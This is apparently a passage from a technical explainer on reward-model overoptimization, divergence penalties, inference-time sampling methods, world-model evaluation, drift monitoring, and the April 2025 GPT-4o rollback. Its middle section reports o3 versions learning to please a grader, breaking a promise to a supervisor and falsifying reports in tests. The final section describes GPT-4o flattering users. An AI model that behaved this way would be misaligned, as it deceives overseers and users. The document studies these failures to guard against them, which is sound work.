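The expected ratio in this formula is $C_\pi$ from the earlier bound on a reward model's error, $\delta\sqrt{C_\pi}$. In the example, the overrated output is so rare that the root-mean-square error $\delta$ on the reference policy's responses is only about 0.03. But $C_\pi$ is about 100,000, so the bound is 10 points, exactly the false gain. A limit on the chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much a given average error can mislead the developer, while a limit on the KL divergence doesn't.

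Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this kind of example into a theorem. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential, meaning that

$$\lim_{z\to\infty}e^{tz}\,P(r>z)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0.$$

Suppose each token simply extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text, as in RLHF. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

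In the proof, the policy raises the probability of scores above $z$ to $c/z$, which adds about $c$ to the average reward. If one response in $z^3$ scores above $z$, the example above is the case $z=1{,}000$ and $c=10$. At $z=1{,}000{,}000$, the gain is still 10 points, but the divergence falls from 0.15 to about 0.0003 nats.

These results hold even when the error depends on true quality. If true quality is light-tailed but the error is heavy-tailed, the policy's predicted reward can grow without limit while its true quality ends up no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

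They also prove that if the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality without limit. Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, so this result gives little assurance.

Current reward models do not seem to have the heavy tails needed for catastrophe. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the reference and raise the average score by about 0.02. These tests cover only one reward model's scores and don't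 rule out heavier tails in later models.

The theorem shows that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but training may not find them. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe, since an output given 1 percent of the time can add at most 1 percent of the reward range to the expected reward. But bounding the reward doesn't make the KL penalty safe, as Fluri and colleagues' worst-case theorem for regularized policies already implied. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty's coefficient $b$ is 0.05. If an output that the reference policy gives one time in a billion wrongly scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the optimal KL-penalized policy gives that output 33 percent of the time.

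### InferenceTimePessimism

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty and applies it when the model answers a prompt, without training the model. The method, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to sample from the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-b\,D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y)-t}{b}\right\},$$

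where the threshold $t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses that score below the threshold get a probability of zero. Above it, the weight grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than $(1+b)/b$ times as likely as before. With $b=0.05$ that factor is 21, so the output that made up 33 percent of the KL-penalized policy's responses now appears at most 21 times in a billion.

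The sampling procedure has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the responses' average weight is 1.
3. Go through a set of $N$ responses from the reference policy and accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first accepted response. If none is accepted, return a fresh draw from the reference policy.

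Capping the weights keeps the procedure practical because the number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/b$. With a KL penalty, that number could grow exponentially in $1/b$.

How well the method can do depends on coverage, here meaning how readily the reference policy produces good responses. Let $C$ be the value of $C_\pi$ for a good policy chosen as the standard of comparison, and $\varepsilon$ the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. If $N$ is large enough, the regret relative to the good policy is at most a constant times

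$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon+bC+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{b}.$$

A large $b$ keeps the method from reaching good but rare responses, which increases the second term, while a small $b$ exposes it to the reward model's errors, which increases the third. Setting $b=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$ balances the two terms and gives regret proportional to $\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$. No method that chooses among sampled responses can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

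Increasing $N$ in best-of-N makes it likelier that the samples include a good response, but also that they include responses the reward model overrates. With the best choice of $N$, its regret bound is proportional to $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, ignoring a logarithm. For $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this factor is 0.22, compared with 0.1 for InferenceTimePessimism. InferenceTimePessimism controls caution separately through $b$, so $N$ only sets the computing budget. Its guarantee therefore holds for any sufficiently large $N$, whereas best-of-N can get steadily worse as $N$ grows.

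The experiments compared Best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, the harder math problems of MATH, and multiple-choice questions in math and chemistry (MMLU). They used the small language model Phi-3-Mini with four reward models, giving 12 combinations of task and reward model. Best-of-N used 8,192 responses per question. On GSM8K with the weakest reward model, Best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the unassisted model, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9 percent. InferenceTimePessimism had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations and trailed by less than one point in the other four, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

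This comparison favors InferenceTimePessimism, which was given the best value of $b$ for each combination, while best-of-N had a fixed and very large $N$. According to the theory, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ would also be close to optimal when every answer is either right or wrong, as in these tests. InferenceTimePessimism is therefore most useful to a developer who cannot tell how many samples are too many, as is usual without a trusted measure of quality.

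### Good answers that are also rare

A cap on how much more likely a response can become limits excellent responses as well as overrated ones. If the reference policy produces an elegant proof once in a million attempts, a 21-fold cap limits the proof's probability to 21 in a million, however reliable the reward model is. Methods such as caution, which penalize individual unfamiliar answers, have the same drawback.

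Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found this pattern in their experiments. InferenceTimePessimism avoided reward hacking but soon stopped improving as the number of samples grew. Their method adjusts the penalty to each prompt, using a family of measures called Tsallis divergences. A parameter $\alpha$ selects the measure, with $\alpha$ near 1 giving the KL divergence and $\alpha=2$ a chi-squared penalty. Each sampled response gets the weight

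$$\left[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r}{b}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

With $b=0.1$, a response that scores 1 gets 11 times the weight of one that scores 0 if $\alpha=2$, and 36 times if $\alpha=1.5$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the factor approaches 22,026.

To choose $\alpha$, the method examines how close the highest scores come to the maximum of 1. Let $r_{(1)}\ge r_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the sorted scores. The Hill estimator, a standard statistic for the tails of distributions, uses the top $k$:

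$$\hat\kappa=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{1-r_{(k+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

With $k=2$ and $\kappa_0=0.1$, top three scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give an $\alpha$ of 1.91, close to the chi-squared penalty. Top three scores of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60 give 1.28, closer to KL.

Hsu and colleagues call a score distribution heavy-tailed when many responses score near the maximum. Their scores all lie between 0 and 1, whereas the theorem of Kwa and colleagues concerns unbounded extremes. The analysis by Hsu and colleagues supports caution when high scores are common, because strong reweighting then adds little reward and increases exposure to error. When high scores are rare, only strong reweighting can pick them out.

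In tests with three small language models and up to 1,024 samples per prompt, Best-of-Tails reached higher true quality than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline that best-of-N showed as the number of samples grew. Results were similar on open-ended instructions, although true quality there meant the score from another reward model.

The method only partly answers the objection. It uses only the scores, so it cannot distinguish an excellent answer from an overrated one. A single outstanding score can even make the method more conservative. In the example above, scores of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.6 give an $\alpha$ of 1.95. A larger $k$ weakens this effect, and Hsu and colleagues set $k$ to about the square root of the number of samples. They acknowledge that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and that their formula for $\alpha$ is a heuristic.

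### Early stopping and limits on visited states

Stopping training early is a simpler way to limit how far a policy departs from its reference. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had the same effect as early stopping. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. The result also doesn't show whether a chi-squared penalty would do better.

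Early stopping requires knowing when true quality has peaked, which the training reward cannot show. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features of its answers. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while a separate measure of true reward stayed near zero. *ARMOR* (2026) describes math models whose training reward keeps rising late in training while their accuracy on held-out questions collapses. A developer therefore needs a separate quality check during training, such as fresh human ratings or questions with known answers.

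PPO limits the size of each update, but hundreds of small updates can still move the policy far from where it started.

For tasks with many steps, the developer must also choose whether to compare the policies' actions or the states they visit. RLHF penalties compare the actions that two policies take in the same state, but one different action can change every state that follows. Suppose a robot reaches a staircase halfway through a 1,000-step episode. The reference policy goes down it 1 percent of the time, and the new policy always does. The policies differ only in this decision, so the KL divergence between their actions averages less than 0.005 nats per step. But the new policy spends half its time downstairs, while the reference policy spends 0.5 percent of its time there. The KL divergence between the shares of time they spend on each floor is about 2 nats.

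Kwa and colleagues cite work by Cassidy Laidlaw and others that proposes limiting this difference in visited states. The limit targets policy-induced shift directly. But a developer who has only recorded data has to use the world model to estimate which states the policy visits, and the model may be wrong. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL divergence between visited states has the same weakness with heavy-tailed errors, so the choice of divergence still matters.

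### What training against a grader can teach

A grader is whatever scores a model's output, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. Training against a grader can make particular high-scoring outputs common, but the model may also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, even where its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

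Researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used a style showed whose preference the model followed. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts between the other parties.

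The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also tests honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
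|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The method also correctly identified whom most of the specially trained models had learned to please. But the trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding evaluations, and all the o3 versions came from one run. Later versions might instead have absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found that none accounted for the change.

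A divergence limit restricts how far training can push a model's responses toward what a flawed grader rewards, but it does not determine why the model gives those responses. A policy that follows the developer's intentions and one that follows the grader may respond identically to every training prompt. They then have the same divergence from the reference policy, whether the developer uses KL or chi-squared, so the penalty cannot favor the policy that follows the developer's intentions. The two may still behave differently when the grader is absent or when they infer that it rewards something else.

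The limit also applies to an average over training prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 offers a chance to deceive the grader, a change of 10 nats on that prompt adds only 0.001 to the average. The early version of o3 was less sensitive to the grader, so stopping sooner might have helped, but the model would have lacked the abilities that the rest of the run added. The experiment compared stages of a single run, so it can't show whether a stronger penalty would have slowed the increase in sensitivity.

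Best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism avoid part of this problem because they choose among the model's responses without changing its weights, so the model cannot learn what the grader rewards. InferenceTimePessimism also applies its cap to each prompt separately. But if the reference policy has already learned to seek reward, staying close to it preserves that behavior.

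## Testing before deployment and monitoring after it

Every constraint depends on assumptions that a developer cannot fully check in advance, so the finished system still needs testing. The cheap and harmless tests should come first:

1. Build one test set for environment shift and another for policy-induced shift.
2. Measure the learned model's error on the new policy's own behavior.
3. Compare predicted results with real ones, using return and task success for a world model and true quality for a reward model.
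4. Search for inputs that make the system fail.
5. Run supervised trials, then release the system gradually with an alarm running and a fallback ready.

### Separate test sets for the two kinds of shift

The developer of a walking robot tests for environment shift by running the old policy under new conditions, such as a wet floor or a heavier load, and for policy-induced shift by running the new policy under the old conditions. If one test changed both, the developer could not tell which change caused a large error. A combined test is still useful because a new gait that is safe on dry ground may slip on a wet floor.

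For the chat assistant, the environment set contains prompts from new groups of users, later dates and other regions, with answers from the old policy. The policy set contains familiar prompts with answers from the new policy. People have to judge these new answers each time the policy changes.

A developer who uses a test set to pick the best of many candidates needs fresh data to judge the winner, because selection inflates its score.

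### Measuring a world model under the new policy

The basic test measures the world model's prediction error at different rollout lengths. The developer runs the new policy on the robot, or in a trusted simulator, from a range of starting states and records the actions and resulting states. The developer then feeds the same actions to the world model and compares its predictions with the recorded states after, for example, 1, 10, 50 and 100 steps. The developer can also use the recordings to compare the model's uncertainty with its error.

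Replaying actions is an open-loop test. In a closed-loop test, the policy reacts to the model's predictions, so an early error can change every later action. A closed-loop test also gives a predicted return to compare with the real one. Suppose the model predicts a return of 60 for the old policy and 80 for the new one, but the actual returns on the robot are 58 and 50. The model overestimates the old policy's return by 2 and the new one's by 30, which suggests that the new policy is exploiting the model's errors.

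Developers should measure task success separately from reward, since a policy can earn reward without finishing the task. Success depends on the planner as well as the world model. In *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models*, Gao, Yang and Kingston (2026) gave several planners the same world model for pushing a block with a real robot. Their tree search solved 29 of 30 problems, and two standard planners solved 23. On problems where the robot first had to move around the block, the tree search solved 9 of 10 and the standard planners solved 5. A developer who sees a low success rate should therefore try another planner before concluding that the model is at fault.

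### Do better-looking or more accurate predictions bring success?

Many recent world models generate video, and developers often compare them by how good the video looks. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested such models in closed loop. An agent proposed several plans, a video model predicted the result of each, and the agent carried out the best one before planning again. When the task was to identify a partly hidden object, the agent succeeded 50.3 percent of the time without a world model and between 55.4 and 64.8 percent with one.

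Success rates rose with controllability, which the researchers measured by how closely the predicted image matched the real one after the same action. The models with the best-looking videos did not reliably have the highest success rates. Fine-tuning one large model on pairs of actions and observations raised its success rate from 58.3 to 62.6 percent.

The gains were much smaller when a robot arm had to handle objects. The best world model raised success from 44.5 to 46.5 percent over 200 episodes, a difference of about four episodes. With a weaker starting policy, the same model raised success from 24.0 to 44.7 percent, so the measured value of a world model also depends on how well the starting policy already performs.

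*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models and averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score. The score correlated at 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with the usefulness of the videos as training data for robots, and 0.360 with task success when the model chose the actions. The paper lists task results for only six models for each of the last two uses. With six models, a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.9, so the gap between 0.600 and 0.360 is little evidence that the score predicts one use better than the other.

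The commercial video generator Wan 2.6 had the highest image quality in the comparison, 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scored only 0.12 for how well its robot arms followed the correct path. CtrlWorld, a model built for robots, scored 0.35 for image quality and 0.48 for the path. Part of this difference arises because CtrlWorld receives the robot's actions as input, while Wan 2.6 receives a text description.

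One large study, *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), seems to find the opposite. It collected 324,000 short rollouts from more than 100 teams in a public competition and chained them into long episodes. Human annotators scored how well each episode matched a real robot's run. Across the submitted models, this score correlated at 0.88 with how consistently objects kept their appearance. But the annotators' 0-to-3 scale gives an extra point for good visuals whether or not the predicted outcome is right, so part of the correlation comes from the scale itself.

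Even on that scale, background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the score. A video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but ignores every action. The study also found that models whose videos were convincing in the first few seconds often lost track of objects and viewpoints over 40 seconds, which short clips would not have shown.

Numerical prediction error is a better guide than appearance, but it is not reliable. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) removed the planner's influence by fixing 128 candidate action sequences for each starting state and running them all in a simulator. They could then check which sequence each model would have picked and how well it worked.

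Further training of existing models reduced their prediction error 25 steps ahead in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method tested, but significantly improved their picks in only 7. On a cube-moving task, one training method cut the error by 23 percent and changed 80 percent of the picks, but only 13 percent improved and 16 percent got worse.

The cause is the one that Min and colleagues identified, that an error common to all candidates doesn't change their order. Lu and colleagues measure the part that can change it. For each starting state, they compute the correlation $\rho$ between the candidates' predicted and true costs. If $\rho$ is positive, the remaining error is

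$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

A correlation of 0.8 leaves an error of 0.6, which falls to 0.31 at a correlation of 0.95. Reductions in this measure had a rank correlation of 0.82 with better picks on separate test data, compared with 0.61 for reductions in ordinary prediction error. One-step error is probably an even worse guide, since SALT planned better than a conventional model despite having a higher one-step error.

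A developer who can run candidate plans in a simulator should report how often the model ranks pairs of plans correctly. Averaging the rankings of models from several training runs can also improve the choice of plan. In a block-pushing task, combining three runs raised the success rate from 89.6 to 92.0 percent, while giving one model three times as many candidates resulted in 89.3 percent.

### Ranking robot policies inside a world model

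Testing eight policies on real robots can take weeks, so several groups have tried ranking policies inside a world model instead. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison with real robots. The Google DeepMind team adapted the video generator Veo to a two-armed robot. They ran eight policies in closed loop on 80 combinations of scene and instruction and checked the predictions, including those for changed conditions, in more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

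The researchers also tested environment shift. They used an image editor to add distracting toys, a colored cloth or an unfamiliar object to handle, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that distractions would do the least harm and unfamiliar objects the most. Predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change, but only a handful were tested. The episodes lasted eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the simulation.

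Other 2026 papers report similar comparisons: *PrimeSim* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), *DreamTrue* (2026) and *BWM* (2026).

| Paper | Policies | How the world model received actions | Compared with | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PrimeSim* | 8 | Closed loop | Simulator | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | From a given sequence | Real robots | 0.983 |
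| *DreamTrue* | 4, on 3 tasks at 2 difficulty levels | From a given sequence | Simulator | 0.937 (ranks) |
| *BWM* | 5, in each of 6 world models | Closed loop | Simulator | 0.483 to 0.986 |

Testing with a given action sequence is easier than closed-loop testing, because the policy never has to react to the world model's images. But closed-loop rankings can also agree with results from real robots. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a world model's ranking of eight policies closely matched a real-world leaderboard, and the agreement improved with more trials.

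High correlations are easier to get when the policies differ widely. The eight policies in the *PrimeSim* test succeeded between 29 and 85 percent of the time in the simulator. A developer more often has to choose between policies with similar success rates, such as 80 and 82 percent. With 300 independent trials of each, the measured difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so even a perfect world model could easily rank them in the wrong order.

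Correlation is also unaffected by constant error. If a model overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 points, the correlation can still be 1, but a developer who requires 90 percent success would approve a policy that achieves 70 percent. Shang and colleagues found that both world models they discuss overestimate success, and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports the same for two others, based on a small test with three policies. One cause is that conventional models show a successful grasp when the real one failed. *DreamTrue* used extra training against such errors, which cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

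The error can also depend on the policy. A comparison model in the *PrimeSim* test underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points, and these are the ones a developer most needs to tell apart.

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how much performance could be lost by trusting a wrong ranking. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real performance between that policy and any other that the world model wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these gaps over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 40, 60 and 65 percent of the time, and the model swaps the last two. Their largest violations are 0, 5 and 5 points, so the MMRV is 3.3 points, or 0.033. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports an MMRV of 0.002, so its world model could have swapped only policies that perform almost equally well.

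World models sometimes make larger mistakes when ranking policies. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested three policies on 17 tasks in five world models. In one setting, some of the models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better on real robots.

These studies mostly rank policies that developers trained outside the world model used for testing. If a policy learned inside a world model, testing it in the same model would again count its exploits of the model's errors as successes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Safe World Models* that such a test is only as reliable as the evaluator is independent of the system under test. A developer can use a second world model, trained on different data, to shortlist policies, but the final choice still requires real trials.

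### Testing a reward model by optimizing against it

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but this can miss errors that ruin a policy. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that always earns the top score. A test set of 2,000 pairs would contain about four such answers, so the trick could lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-N sampling would pick such an answer for 1.6 percent of prompts when N is 16 and for 63 percent when N is 1,000.

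*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder fixed test for reward models and checked what its scores predict. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25 percent. Most prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

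The benchmark predicted best-of-N results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests. But 16 answers per question were too few to reveal rare answers that exploit a reward model's errors.

The benchmark predicted results in reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models using PPO. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they suited the policy. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they started from a different fine-tuned model than it did, even when both descended from the same pretrained model. Training the reward model on a different mix of prompts also hurt results.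 Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

The PPO results also understate the danger. For each reward model, they include only the best checkpoint from its runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still look good.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.26 with their results in best-of-N and 0.37 with their results after PPO. Two older tests of personalization did worse, with 0.09 for best-of-N and at most 0.14 for PPO. The reported values are consistent with a ranking of six reward models, which suggests a very small comparison. If there were six, even 0.37 would be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

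RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results well, but Personalized RewardBench barely does. One likely reason is that RewardBench 2 and its follow-up tests both mostly reward correct answers, whereas personal taste varies from user to user. Developers should therefore trust a benchmark only for uses similar to those its makers tested. The same caution applies to HARVE's benchmark of matched good and hacked answers, which covers only known patterns.

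The more informative test is to optimize against the reward model and measure true quality as optimization increases. For best-of-N, the developer can try 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 samples. For reinforcement learning, the developer can save checkpoints at increasing KL divergence from the reference policy. People, or a program that checks answers, then grade a few hundred responses at each stage without seeing the reward. Overoptimization begins where the grades start to fall while the reward keeps rising. The grades must come from a different source than the training reward, or they may share its errors.

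### Inputs chosen to break a world model

Ordinary tests sample likely situations, so they can miss the unlikely ones that an attacker would use to cause a failure. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues follow errors through six stages: observation, memory, prediction, planning, action and the feedback used for updates. An attacker could tamper with any of them, for example by altering the training data or slightly changing what a camera sees.

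In one of their examples, a robot approaches an obstacle that is temporarily out of sight, and its internal state loses the obstacle's location. The world model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and by the time the obstacle is back in view, the robot may be too close to stop. This can happen by accident, or an attacker can cause it by interfering with the camera at the right moment. The robot may collide even if the prediction step works perfectly, so the developer has to test all the steps together.

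Ensemble disagreement offers limited protection, because members that learned from the same tampered data may agree on the attacker's preferred prediction.

The survey lists defenses such as MOPO's uncertainty penalties and shields that block unsafe actions. The best measured gains in the work covered here concern natural variation, such as changes in friction, rather than attacks. When Seo and Bajcsy used their worst-case predictions to choose among a policy's proposed actions, the success rate on a real robot arm rose from 35 to 70 percent. Unlike friction, an attacker can study a defense and look for a way around it, so a fair test has to account for this.

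World models can also help find dangerous inputs. Choromanski and colleagues edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and ran a policy in their Veo simulator. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it left a pair of scissors inside a laptop it was told to close. The researchers reproduced both failures on the real robot with props. Searching in simulation endangers nobody, but it can miss any hazard that the video model depicts wrongly.

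### Drift alarms

After deployment, a robot can check its world model continuously, because each new sensor reading shows whether the last prediction was right. Suppose a conformal bound should contain 95 percent of one-step errors. In 500 steps, the expected number of misses is $500\times0.05=25$. If misses are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{500\times0.05\times0.95}\approx4.9.$$

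If the robot records 45 misses, that is 4.1 standard deviations above the expected number. The chance of at least 45 misses without any shift is about 1 in 8,000, so the alarm should sound.

At 50 steps a second, however, 500 steps take ten seconds. A robot that runs this test on every ten-second window runs it 8,640 times a day and would average about one false alarm a day. The developer can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold or requiring two alarms in a row, but either change slows the response.

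Consecutive steps are also rarely independent, since one bad footfall can cause several misses. If 62 percent of misses are followed by another miss, rather than 5 percent, the standard deviation roughly doubles to 9.7, and 45 misses is only two standard deviations above the expected number. That would happen by chance in a few percent of windows, or hundreds of times a day. The developer should therefore set the threshold by counting misses in whole windows of held-out recordings. An hour of walking contains only 360 separate windows, too few to show which count would occur by chance only once in 8,000 windows.

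The total number of misses can also hide a dangerous change. If stumbles make up 1 percent of steps and the bound starts to fail on all of them, 500 steps contain at most about five extra misses, which is roughly one standard deviation of the total. Counting misses during stumbles separately would reveal the change much sooner.

A chat assistant has no sensor that measures the true quality of its answers. Its developer can track the mix of languages and topics in the prompts, the length of the answers and the disagreement among reward models. These measures can show that something has changed but not whether the answers got worse, so the developer also needs regular human judgments. Suppose the reward model normally matches human judgments on 70 percent of comparisons. In a weekly sample of 400, that is 280 matches, with a standard deviation of about 9, so a week with only 250 would justify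 an investigation.

### Fallbacks and retraining

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do. A robot can slow down, switch to an older walking policy or ask a person to take over. Cutting the power is often a bad choice for a legged robot because it may fall mid-stride. The fallback should not depend on the world model that triggered the alarm, and the developer has to test the fallback from the awkward positions the robot may be in when an alarm goes off. For a chat assistant, the natural fallback is the previous version, if the company keeps it ready to run.

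Falling back to the old policy also helps to find the cause of the world model's errors. If the errors stay high, the environment has probably changed. If they return to normal, the new policy had probably moved beyond the model's training data. A faulty sensor can look like a changed environment, so the developer should check the sensors before collecting any new data.

A short disturbance, such as one icy patch, requires the fallback but not retraining. If the change lasts but the model still ranks actions correctly despite larger errors, wider error bounds may be enough. If it ranks actions wrongly, it needs new data, including failures, from the conditions or behavior that caused the errors. For a reward model, this means new comparisons of the current policy's answers.

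The developer should set aside part of the new data for calibration and testing. Retraining automatically on all incoming data is risky because it may contain the system's own mistakes or an attacker's inputs. A retrained model also has new errors for a policy to exploit, so the developer must rerun all the tests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A system can pass most of its tests and still fail, as happened with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback from users, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

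The new feedback signal, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped weaken the main check on flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and took too little account of how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Before release, the model went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline tests of areas such as math, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. No release test measured flattery, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

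The warnings came from expert testers who talked with the model, some of whom reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not name flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check because it shared a bias with the training. The update rewarded answers that users rated highly, and the test relied partly on similar ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, it would raise both the training reward and the test results. An independent measure, such as having raters look specifically for unjustified agreement, could have distinguished flattery from real improvement.

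The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

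OpenAI then said it would change its release process by adding tests for flattery and treating problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In training, it planned to put more emphasis on users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people tire of, but some people may remain satisfied with an assistant that always agrees with them.
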